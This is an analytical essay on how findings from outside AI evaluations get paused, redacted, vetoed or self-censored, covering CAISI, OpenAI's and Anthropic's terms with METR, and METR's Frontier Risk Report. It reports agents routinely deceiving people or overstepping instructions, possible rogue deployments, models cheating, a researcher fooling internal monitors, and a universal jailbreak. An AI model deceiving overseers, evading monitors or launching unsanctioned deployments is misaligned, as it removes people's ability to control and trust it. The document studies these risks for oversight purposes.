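A week later, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out the order. According to Gizmodo's summary of that report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials were increasingly worried that advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. The officials expected CAISI to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some people in the administration thought the order gave another group a job CAISI was already doing.

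The security concern is a good reason to withhold details such as how a model broke into a network, which could help an attacker do the same. It is a weaker reason to withhold the fact that CAISI tested a model already on sale, or a general summary of the model's performance. CAISI had published such summaries since November 2024 without including instructions for attackers.

Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials on 26 June about the reported order. He supported a role for the NSA but asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI, in its reports on DeepSeek, had warned businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

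CAISI then published two more reports, on GLM-5.2 on 17 July and on Kimi K3 on 23 July, so the pause was either incomplete or temporary. Officials may have exempted Chinese models, or relaxed the order and then tightened it again.

In August, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, sent the Commerce Department questions with a deadline of 1 September. He asked what justified blocking CAISI's reports and removing the documents about its testing agreements. He also pointed out that the reports CAISI did publish reportedly no longer included findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025 had covered censorship, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is about capabilities, safeguards and security.

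CAISI may have stopped testing for censorship, or it may have continued without publishing the results. Khanna's letter allows for both, since he also asked whether CAISI would run such tests on future models. Outsiders can't tell whether a missing topic was untested or unreported, just as they can't tell whether a missing report means no evaluation took place.

By November, the centre, now called CAISSI, had no permanent director. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, reports that it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others thought closer ties might bring the centre more prominence and money. In late November the only news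 item on NIST's page for the centre was the GLM-5.2 report from July.

A shortage of money and staff could also explain that silence, alone or together with the reported order. The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It lost one director in April within days of his appointment and the next in July, and other staff have left. Such a small organisation would probably publish less after those losses even if nobody stopped it. Only internal records could separate the effects of the shortage from those of the order.

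### A testing framework that is itself secret

The rules for the new tests are also unpublished. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had still not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News. By then, the nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reports the group's complaint that agencies had revealed very little about how they test advanced models.

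The lawsuit had some effect. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported in mid-September that the government had handed over 132 pages, though he thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that two Democratic senators asked the administration in October how far the industry had influenced it. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September.

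This secrecy makes it harder to estimate how many government tests went unreported. Under the executive order, officials set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The threshold isn't public, so outsiders don't know which models qualify, let alone which companies volunteered. If it were public, they could work out roughly which models qualified and ask about each one.

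### Why unreported engagements are hard to count

An evaluator with nothing to hide may still be unable to help count engagements. METR, for example, has a rule against confirming that it lacks access to a model. Suppose a journalist asks every month whether METR has access to a developer's next model. If staff answer "no" for eleven months and "no comment" in the twelfth, the journalist can guess that access has begun. To keep that secret, staff have to refuse to answer in the first eleven months too.

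METR gives its staff standard replies to sensitive questions and rehearses the replies in mock interviews. Outside official communications, staff are also supposed to avoid saying that no developer has anything close to a certain ability, because a listener could take this as a report on unreleased models. METR treats forecasting on public prediction markets as a possible leak if staff may have inside knowledge of the subject. Only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, so most METR staff could not compile a complete list of current engagements.

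The secrecy rule applies before anyone knows how a test will turn out, so it hides good and bad results equally. It could contribute to publication bias only if developers and evaluators lifted it more readily after favourable results, and outsiders cannot check that without knowing which engagements took place.

The number of unreported engagements also depends on when they are counted. Anthropic released the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and METR's report on it is dated 30 October, so a count made in August would have included that engagement as unreported. METR's report on GPT-4o appeared about three months after the model. Engagements on models that a developer never releases may stay secret indefinitely, even if the evaluator found nothing wrong.

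Reports also don't correspond one-to-one with engagements. METR covered OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in one report, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet appears in two. Apollo's work on Claude Opus 4.6 is described only in a short passage of a system card, which one researcher might count as a published result and another as a missing one. Careful readers of the same documents could therefore disagree about the number of unreported engagements, even without considering those that left no trace.

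## Findings published only with the developer's consent

Outsiders may know that an evaluator tested a model but never learn what the evaluator found. Many contracts give the developer some power over what the evaluator publishes, up to a veto over the whole text, while others give it none. These terms determine which findings the developer can block.

### Four forms of consent

Millrace, the fictional evaluator in the first section, found that Corran's model took over a simulated network in six of ten attempts, that rewording requests got past its filters, and that the model seemed to behave differently when it was being tested.

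Under the strongest form of consent, Millrace cannot publish until Corran approves the whole text. Corran can remove all three findings, have Millrace change "dangerous" to "improved", or block publication entirely. If it blocks publication, the public may never learn that Millrace tested the model.

A narrower clause lets Corran remove only non-public facts. Millrace controls its opinions and wording, but Corran can strike out the six successes in ten and the account of how the filters failed, because neither is public. Millrace can still publish its verdict, unless the contract also counts conclusions drawn from non-public material as non-public, which would let Corran remove them. OpenAI had that power over METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol. With a definition that broad, the clause can block almost as much as a veto over the whole text.

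A contract can instead require only advance notice. Millrace sends Corran the draft, Corran replies with corrections and objections, and Millrace decides what to change. Similarly, security researchers often report a flaw privately to the software company and publish after a fixed period. Corran cannot delete anything, but it can persuade Millrace to drop a finding. It can also fix the filters before publication, so that the finding is out of date when it appears.

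An evaluator that tests a released model independently usually does not need the developer's consent to publish, so the developer cannot veto its findings. However, Millrace could not have measured the takeover rate on a released model that refuses to attack networks. An evaluator that is free to publish everything it finds may therefore have less to report than one that accepted restrictions.

### The terms developers set

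In its 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute recorded what five developers let their evaluators publish.

| Developer | Publication terms reported in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Evaluators may publish after the company reviews and possibly redacts the text |
| OpenAI | The same for tests before release, with prior approval; no approval for independent tests of a released model |
| Google DeepMind | No right to publish recorded; the company's own staff write the reports |
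| xAI | Evaluators may publish after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Evaluators may publish without approval once the model is out |

Z.ai's terms look the most generous, since they don't require an evaluator to get the company's permission to publish. The only evaluator Z.ai named, however, was the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which answers to a government ministry and may still need the state's permission.

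A developer with a right to "review and possible redaction" might remove only trade secrets, or it might remove anything it dislikes. OpenAI's terms are more specific, according to contract excerpts it published in November 2025. Evaluators may use their work for research and academic publication if the use is not commercial, discloses no confidential information without written permission, and has OpenAI's written approval before publication.

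OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its review to those two grounds. If OpenAI refused to approve an accurate and harmless report, nothing in the published wording would entitle the evaluator to publish it anyway.

The contracts also treat the outputs of "Non-Public Models" as confidential. A model is non-public if the general public does not have access to it on the proposed publication date, so a release makes some results easier to publish. But the definition applies to individual versions and snapshots, so an evaluator that tested an early version, or one without safeguards, may hold results about a model that OpenAI never releases. Under the terms in one excerpt, confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, most buyers will have moved on to newer models.

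OpenAI kept its power of approval into 2026. METR needed approval from the company's communications and legal teams for its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and again in June 2026 for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook for outside evaluations asked evaluators to describe their methods, budgets and validity checks in detail, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". The playbook did not change who decides what those concerns cover.

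Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclosed that Anthropic could veto their METR review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions. After hearing Anthropic's comments, the reviewers changed some wording and a point of method but did not change their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced a new policy on evaluators, and expected the terms of future reviews to be different.

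Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) stated that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. METR published two pieces about the company on 5 November. Anthropic could redact only non-public information from them, and METR could tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

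Google accepted a similar limit in METR's 2026 pilot. Participating developers approved the release of non-public evidence but, according to METR, "had no editorial control". xAI and Z.ai gave their answers in 2025, and either company may have changed its terms since.

### GPT-5: a reassuring verdict with three deletions

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the text of METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, so they could have material removed even though OpenAI had no reason to dislike the conclusion. METR judged that further small improvements to similar models were unlikely to create a catastrophic risk, either by automating AI research or by enabling a model to copy itself and operate outside anyone's control.

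Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what had come out:

- further details, and some specific wording, of an "assurance checklist"
- some longer extracts from the model's reasoning
- some context about an interim report that METR gave OpenAI on 1 August

Sato said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought the review was reasonable for a public post that METR had not intended as formal oversight.

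The deletions still make the report harder to judge. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers to the checklist made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR was therefore relying partly on the company it was evaluating, and OpenAI removed some of the detail that would help readers decide how far to trust those answers.

METR had another AI system read GPT-5's reasoning. This check found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. With longer extracts of that reasoning, outside researchers could have looked for signs that METR had missed or misread.

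The verdict favoured OpenAI, so the case cannot show how the company would have treated an unfavourable one. The report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has the same limitation, because METR called that model a low-risk incremental improvement.

### Anthropic: an adverse verdict with most of the key evidence removed

In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk that AI would speed up AI research faster than anyone could manage. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe AI had doubled its pace.

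METR read a private version of the same report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97.

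Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was less than twofold was defensible, since the figure was 1.97. But a reader given only that statement could easily imagine 1.3 or 1.5. METR judged that the public report had understated the acceleration and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. Unlike Anthropic, METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

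METR published a longer study of the acceleration itself on the same day. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, for the study, METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, mostly for analysing data.

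METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3. Its estimate measures something different from the "factor of 2" in Anthropic's own report, because it compares the company with its past and so includes any gains from extra staff or computing power. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

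Anthropic let METR publish its conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to the report. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

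### What a reader can check without the evidence

Readers can still examine the benchmark part of METR's argument. It uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into a single scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR also published estimates that fit its conclusion less well. The figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable methods, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR said the lower figure might be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. A sceptic can use the 1.4 to dispute the conclusion without any secret data.

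Some of the scores come from models that outsiders cannot run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and then continued at its old pace. The unreleased models' scores count against that reading, but readers have to trust Anthropic and METR that those scores are correct.

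On other points, readers have only METR's judgement. METR found no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Judging whether a doubling is a temporary burst or the start of much faster progress depends largely on that analysis. Readers also cannot work out for themselves how much of the acceleration AI caused.

The reader has to trust METR's scientific judgement as well as its honesty. METR reports that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to put it together. Another competent team might have reached a different number from the same material.

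Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, had warned of this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She accepts that outside scientists must generally trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult scientific questions rather than have to trust the evaluators' answers. Without the evidence, they can't tell a thorough investigation from a careless one, and a company could more easily get away with choosing a friendly evaluator.

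Outsiders have some indirect reasons to trust METR's verdict. METR spent far longer on this assessment than evaluators usually get before a release. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected a large acceleration, so it had not set out to confirm one. Future scores from released models will also provide a test. If Anthropic's public progress falls back to its old rate, that could mean METR's estimate was too high or that the acceleration was temporary. Outsiders may be unable to tell which without the redacted evidence.

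### Does a need for consent mean that the record is biased?

A developer that can veto publication could bias the published record, but the veto alone does not prove that it has. If the developer refused consent equally often whatever the results, fewer findings would be published, but the record would not be biased. Showing bias therefore requires evidence that refusals or redactions depend on the results.

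Developers do not suppress every adverse finding. Several have passed a developer's review, or at least become public after the evaluator worked with the developer's cooperation. In its May 2026 review, mentioned in the first section, METR criticized Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR also announced in 2026 that testers had found new vulnerabilities in the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents.

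In 2025 Anthropic gave METR both the full text and the redacted public version of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, which let METR check the redactions. METR judged them justified on balance (METR, 2025), and this is better evidence than a developer's assurance because METR could see what was missing. METR could repeat the comparison in March 2026, when it received five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of its next sabotage report (METR, 2026).

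Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the best evidence on the other side. Anthropic said publicly that its research was not yet twice as fast, but left out its own view that it might be. This made the situation look less serious than the company privately thought it might be. But Anthropic was wording its own report, and it did not use a veto to stop METR from pointing out the difference. Its motive is also unclear, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown that September and named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern.

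In October, Anthropic cut nothing from METR's review of the section on misalignment, but in November it cut most of the key evidence from METR's study of research speed. It might have objected more to the November findings, but the two pieces of work were also very different. The October reviewers had read a single internal report, while the November team had examined data on training and computing power, which competitors would badly want. With only these two cases, an outsider cannot tell how much the cuts were due to the findings and how much to the subject.

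Anthropic did not remove the verdict in either case, so neither counts as a missing report. Redacting the evidence can still weaken an adverse verdict that is published. Readers may reasonably discount an alarming conclusion presented with little evidence, but they often scrutinize a reassuring one less. If developers redacted the evidence for both equally, the alarming reports might lose more credibility.

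Published adverse findings also cannot show how many others a developer blocked. Suppose Millrace produces 100 results for Corran, 30 of them adverse, and Corran blocks six of the adverse ones. The published record then contains 24 adverse results out of 94, or 26 per cent instead of 30. Each published report could truthfully state that Corran had changed none of its conclusions, and the 24 adverse results would make Corran look open to criticism.

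An evaluator's public statements about a developer's review may themselves need the developer's approval. METR said, in material that OpenAI had approved, that OpenAI's review had not changed METR's conclusions. An evaluator whose report a developer blocked might be unable to tell anyone, particularly if the contract's terms were confidential. The known cases include no documented example of a developer vetoing an adverse verdict, but this is weak evidence that such vetoes are rare, because they could be fairly common and still go unreported.

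### Why developers and evaluators withhold information

Withholding some findings protects the public. In May 2026 OpenAI reported that UK AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that got past its safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. The testers built software that kept the method working over long tasks, even after individual requests were blocked. Anyone who obtained that software while the flaw was unfixed could have used it for real attacks.

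Governments that test AI models accept this argument. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* belongs to a series by an international network of public testing bodies. It recommends as much transparency as possible by default, but lists three kinds of material that evaluators may need to withhold:

- data with dangerous contents, such as questions and answers about making weapons
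- methods for defeating safeguards
- test questions that developers might later use, even by accident, to train their models

Keeping test questions secret protects the test, because a model that has already seen them can score well without having the ability they are supposed to measure. Evaluators therefore have their own reason to withhold the questions, even when the developer would let them publish everything.

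Publishing a flaw before the developer has fixed it creates a more temporary problem. If testers publish a way around a company's monitoring on the day they find it, attackers can use it until the company fixes the flaw. The people most at risk may be customers who had no part in the decision to publish.

Trade secrets can also bear on safety. Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information could be misused and some, such as computing and training information, is commercially sensitive. A company that discovers how to double its rate of progress has a commercial reason to keep the method private, but someone who fears that AI is advancing too quickly also has reason to hesitate before giving it to every other developer. By that reasoning, Anthropic's November redactions may have slowed the race that METR was trying to measure.

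Secrecy also harms safety. Cotra points out that AI companies learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Withholding details that would help a rival build models faster may also mean withholding details that would help it monitor them better, since both may appear in the same document.

The strongest argument for confidentiality is that it can give evaluators access they would otherwise be refused. Few companies would let outsiders examine unreleased models and internal forecasts if the outsiders could publish whatever they saw. A deep investigation can be more useful than a shallow one even if the report on it is heavily redacted. Without the November arrangement, readers would have had Anthropic's public statement that the speed-up was less than twofold, but no independent team to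 tell them that this was an understatement. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but accepted them if the alternative was no report.

### Details, verdicts and the existence of a test

These reasons apply mostly to details. An attacker needs the jailbreak itself and gains much less from learning that UK AISI found one. OpenAI's account shows that a developer can disclose that a serious flaw exists, and even roughly how testers exploited it, without publishing the method.

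The Canadian guidance makes much the same distinction. When evaluators must withhold a dataset, the department asks them to explain how they built and checked it, and perhaps to supply harmless examples. When they withhold an attack method, they should still describe the test in general terms. The department also asks every evaluator to state what the test was for, which model it covered, how uncertain the results are and what conflicts of interest might affect them. A developer that kept the whole test secret would prevent the evaluator from meeting these minimum requirements.

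The department also distinguishes between audiences. The developer may need the full details of a flaw to fix it, and a government or another trusted body may be able to receive sensitive evidence under controls, while the public gets a safer summary. This could partly solve the problem of Anthropic's redactions, because other experts could check METR's reasoning without giving the data to Anthropic's competitors. Mowshowitz proposes a less voluntary version, in which Congress would subpoena the full report.

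Even a short verdict can reveal sensitive information. If an evaluator announces that a particular filter has failed, attackers know where to look, so the developer can reasonably ask for time to repair it. News that an evaluator is testing a model may reveal an unannounced product, and METR's confidentiality policy covers such facts. Both reasons for confidentiality usually weaken once the developer has fixed the filter or released the model, so they support a delay more readily than permanent silence.

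Trade secrets are harder to separate from conclusions. Anthropic let METR publish the estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of progress, even though the figure showed competitors that such a speed-up was possible and perhaps encouraged them to look for it. A developer that wants to suppress a conclusion on commercial grounds would need to explain what competitors could do with it that they could not already do with that estimate.

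A developer can require secrecy in exchange for access without holding a veto over the conclusions. Anthropic could block the October review entirely, although METR's reviewers had seen only an internal report. The company gave another METR team much deeper access but kept only the power to redact non-public information. That team was free to publish its verdict, though it could not show readers most of its best evidence.

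## Self-censorship by evaluators who need future access

Self-censorship means leaving out or softening a claim that one is free to publish, for fear of the consequences. For an evaluator of unreleased models, the obvious consequence to fear is losing future access, because it will probably want to examine the same developer's next model and the developer decides whether it can. METR was free to publish its verdict when it studied the speed of Anthropic's research in November 2026, but an evaluator in that position may still hold something back.

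### Telling self-censorship from caution

Suppose the fictional evaluator Millrace has a contract that protects Corran's secrets but gives Corran no say over Millrace's opinions. Millrace writes nothing about how Corran monitors its systems, because the contract forbids it. It also leaves out hints that the model behaves differently under test, because it had no time to check them and would have left them out for any developer. Only the third omission is self-censorship. Millrace's staff can show that Corran tested its own filters carelessly, but they leave this out because they hope to test Corran's next model.

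Millrace is censoring itself if it omits a claim that it would have published about a developer it never expected to work with again. Outsiders can rarely tell, because an omission looks the same in the report whatever the reason for it. Millrace's own staff may find it hard to tell too, since someone who dreads an awkward call with Corran can easily decide that the evidence was a bit weak.

Fear of losing access can also raise the standard of proof for unflattering findings. Suppose Millrace has made 20 minor observations that flatter Corran and 20 that don't, and its confidence in each group is spread evenly from 50 to 100 per cent. It publishes flattering observations if it is at least 70 per cent sure of them, but unflattering ones only if it is at least 90 per cent sure. It therefore publishes 12 flattering observations and four unflattering ones, so a quarter of the published observations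 are unflattering, compared with half of all those it made. Millrace could honestly say that it left out the other 16 unflattering observations because it was not certain enough of them.

Softened claims are harder to spot than missing ones. Anton Leicht's essay *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was a current model, describes how readers interpret the same result in opposite ways. Evaluators typically report that a model did something under certain conditions. Worried readers notice what the model did, while sceptics notice that the testers had set it up to do so. An evaluator can therefore make a finding sound milder by emphasizing the conditions, even if every number in the report is correct.

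### What a critical claim costs the evaluator

A simple formula shows which claims an evaluator has most reason to drop. Let A be the value to the evaluator of each future engagement with the developer, in access, information, influence and perhaps fees. Let δ (delta) be the weight that the evaluator gives to the next engagement compared with the present one. It lies between 0 and 1, because people care less about later benefits and because the next engagement may never happen. The engagement after that has a weight of δ², and so on, so all the future engagements together are worth:

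δA + δ²A + δ³A + … = δA / (1 − δ)

Let q be the amount by which publishing an adverse claim raises the chance of losing access for good, and B the value that the evaluator places on publishing it. The evaluator gains by publishing if:

B > qδA / (1 − δ)

If A is 1 and δ is 0.8, future access is worth as much as four engagements. If q is also 0.25, the threshold is 1, so the evaluator will publish the claim only if it values publishing it more than one engagement.

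The table applies this to five claims that Millrace could make about Corran. The values are invented, and the threshold is four times q.

| Claim | B | q | Threshold | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corran took a week to answer safety questions | 0.2 | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| Rewording got past the filters, until Corran fixed them | 0.8 | 0.25 | 1 | No |
| Corran tested its own filters carelessly | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | No |
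| The model took over a network in six of ten attempts | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | Yes |
| Corran should not release the model | 6 | 0.9 | 3.6 | Yes |

When claims carry the same risk, the evaluator drops the minor ones first, so Millrace leaves out the slow answers and the repaired filters but publishes the network attacks. The claim about careless testing matters more than either of the minor ones, but Millrace drops it too, because it would embarrass people at Corran and so carries twice the risk. Millrace can lose at most four engagements over any claim, so it will publish any claim it values more than those engagements. An evaluator like this would not hide a looming catastrophe, but it might leave out much of what would help readers judge how carefully a company works.

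The formula understates the problem because it treats publication as a yes-or-no choice. Publishing the takeover rate in full brings Millrace a net gain of 2, since the claim is worth 3 and the risk of losing access carries an expected loss of 1. Millrace could instead write that the model's "cyber capabilities have improved". If this vaguer line is worth 2.5 and raises the risk of losing access by only 0.05, the net gain is 2.3, so Millrace does better by softening a finding it would otherwise have published in full.

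An evaluator that decides about claims one at a time can also remove more than it would have agreed to remove all at once, even if each cut is small and looks reasonable. Suppose Millrace has ten minor criticisms, each worth 0.3. If it weighs each one separately against a threshold of 1, it drops them all. But if Corran would react to the report as a whole, with the same q of 0.25, the ten criticisms together are worth 3 and Millrace should publish them.

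If the evaluator is more patient and δ rises to 0.9, the future is worth nine engagements and the threshold rises to 2.25. An evaluator that plans to work with a developer for many years therefore has more reason to self-censor than one that is about to close. If other developers would also turn away an evaluator known for harsh reports, it could lose their engagements too.

A reputation for candour has the opposite effect, because it gives the evaluator something to gain from criticism. If it adds 0.3 to the value of every critical claim, the finding about the repaired filters is worth 1.1, and Millrace publishes it after all. It may also reduce q, since a developer that wants the public to believe a favourable verdict needs an evaluator that sometimes publishes unfavourable ones. But readers can reward only the candour they see. They will remember that Millrace advised against a release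 but never learn that it left out ten small criticisms, so reputation gives evaluators more reason to publish prominent findings than minor ones.

### How METR produced its Frontier Risk Report

Nobody outside an evaluator can measure B or q, but METR has described how wanting good relations with developers affected one large project. Most evaluators test a single model shortly before its release. METR (2025) instead planned to assess the risk of losing control of AI across each company as a whole and combine the results into a public industry report. It published the first, the *Frontier Risk Report*, on 19 May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the assessment, which covered the month from 16 February.

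METR asked whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving.

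According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR added its own tests, including eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's infrastructure. In a related project, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

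METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. It sent them a draft a week before planned publication to inform them, not to ask for their approval. During that week, METR made minor corrections and added information the companies offered. It had previously needed companies' approval for some of its evaluation reports, so it regarded the new terms as a meaningful improvement.

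METR's main finding was adverse, concluding that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish the job or to look as if they had. METR also found that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if a company was determined to shut it down, though it expected this to change within months.

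### The right to leave without a trace

METR let every participating company withdraw without the public learning that it had taken part, until the company approved the release of any non-public information. METR wrote its private reports before that step, so a company could in principle read the findings, dislike them and withdraw.

Suppose five companies join such an assessment and one receives a damning private report. If that company leaves, the public report covers only the other four. Every sentence in it may be true, but it makes the industry look safer than the evaluator found. Readers can't treat the company's absence as bad news because they don't know it ever joined. The four companies in METR's report all stayed. If a fifth had left, METR could not have told anyone without breaking its promise.

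The evaluator also has more to lose from a harsh private report if the developer can exit silently. In the formula, when a developer reacts badly to a published claim, the evaluator loses only future engagements, worth four in the earlier example. If the developer leaves midway, the evaluator also loses the present engagement, for a total loss of five. With q at 0.25, this raises the threshold from 1 to 1.25. The evaluator may also lose the chance to publish anything about that company.

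METR acknowledged that it offered this right partly because it needed good relations with companies. It was asking four competitors to open their most advanced models and internal records to outsiders, in a process nobody had tried before, and a company that can leave quietly risks less by joining. A stricter design might have produced a report on fewer companies, or no report. METR said that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public.

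### What METR left out

METR's relations with the companies also influenced smaller decisions during the work. Participants could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves, and METR set itself a fairly high bar for objecting. It disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it called a subjective judgement. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark where they had been.

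The companies had the right to make these redactions, so the redactions themselves were not self-censorship. But METR was free to argue against them, and it argued less than it might have if it had not needed the companies' goodwill. A developer with a limited right to redact may remove more than it needs to if the evaluator is reluctant to object.

METR also says that it sometimes chose to leave out unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that had little bearing on its main assessment. It did not say what these claims were or how many there were. METR gave this as an example of how working relationships had affected the report, and it mentioned only unflattering claims, which suggests that it required stronger evidence for criticism than for praise. However, careful authors drop weak, marginal points whomever they concern, and METR may also have dropped weak favourable claims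 without thinking them worth mentioning.

The formula predicts this kind of omission. A claim that is hard to defend and has little to do with the main question is worth little to the evaluator, so even a small risk of giving offence outweighs its value. Readers lose almost nothing when an evaluator omits one such claim, but several together might have shown a pattern, for example that one company answered questions less carefully than the others.

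METR also tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. The public may have lost more from this than from the dropped claims. If monitoring was much weaker at one company, its customers, staff and regulators would have good reason to want to know which one. METR may also have had methodological reasons, because a company that discloses more about its failures can look worse than one that discloses less. Comparisons could also have discouraged the frankest companies from returning for the next assessment, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026.

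METR still stands by its claims and conclusions. The finding about rogue deployments gives some support to this, because an evaluator trying mainly to please four AI companies would probably not have published it. Outsiders cannot check whether the omitted material would have made the report more critical of any one company. They know about the omissions only because METR disclosed them, and an evaluator that self-censors heavily has little reason to do that. The disclosure is therefore poor evidence that METR holds back more than other evaluators do.

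A reader who commented on METR's online summary concluded that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". That is probably true of access to any one company's unreleased models, which METR cannot get elsewhere. But *The situation we are in* (Haggstrom, 2026) reproduces a public statement by METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, that METR was struggling to run all the evaluations and assessments that companies and governments were asking for. If one company turned METR away, its staff would have plenty of other work, which lowers A, but any report on the whole industry would be missing that company.

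### What METR's staff may say about developers

Evaluators can also restrain themselves through standing rules. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff must not comment on developers on the basis of non-public information. They must support any comment rigorously with public information and add a caveat that they have done so. They may make specific points about a developer but should avoid overall or blanket statements.

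METR gives staff examples of acceptable remarks, such as saying that a developer's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends, or that METR found one developer's model better than another's at general autonomous tasks.

These rules mainly prevent leaks, and they apply to praise as much as to criticism. Where a contract requires the same silence, staff who follow the rules are not censoring themselves. But the rules still affect what the public hears. Suppose a METR researcher has seen alarming internal records at one company and nothing alarming at another. If asked at a conference which company is more careful, the researcher may discuss the companies' published safety policies but may not share an overall impression based on the records. An outsider who has seen neither company's records can answer more freely but is less informed.

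METR's rules allow staff to compare named developers' models on the basis of its published results, so it has no general objection to comparisons. That it tried to avoid them in the *Frontier Risk Report* probably had more to do with that project, because the participating companies had supplied confidential information and could withdraw from it.

Barnes's statement shows that METR's leaders do speak bluntly. She wrote that AI systems capable of causing human extinction would likely be developed, quite possibly within a few years. She described the situation as chaotic and rushed, with models regularly violating their users' intentions and developers training models on material they had meant to avoid. She also thought any reasonable civilisation would be going much more slowly.

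Barnes did not name a company. Criticism of the whole industry gives no single developer much reason to retaliate, so q is low even when the criticism is severe. Her statement is good evidence that METR is not generally timid, but weaker evidence that it would criticize one developer as harshly if it hoped to work with that developer again.

### Critics who kept their access

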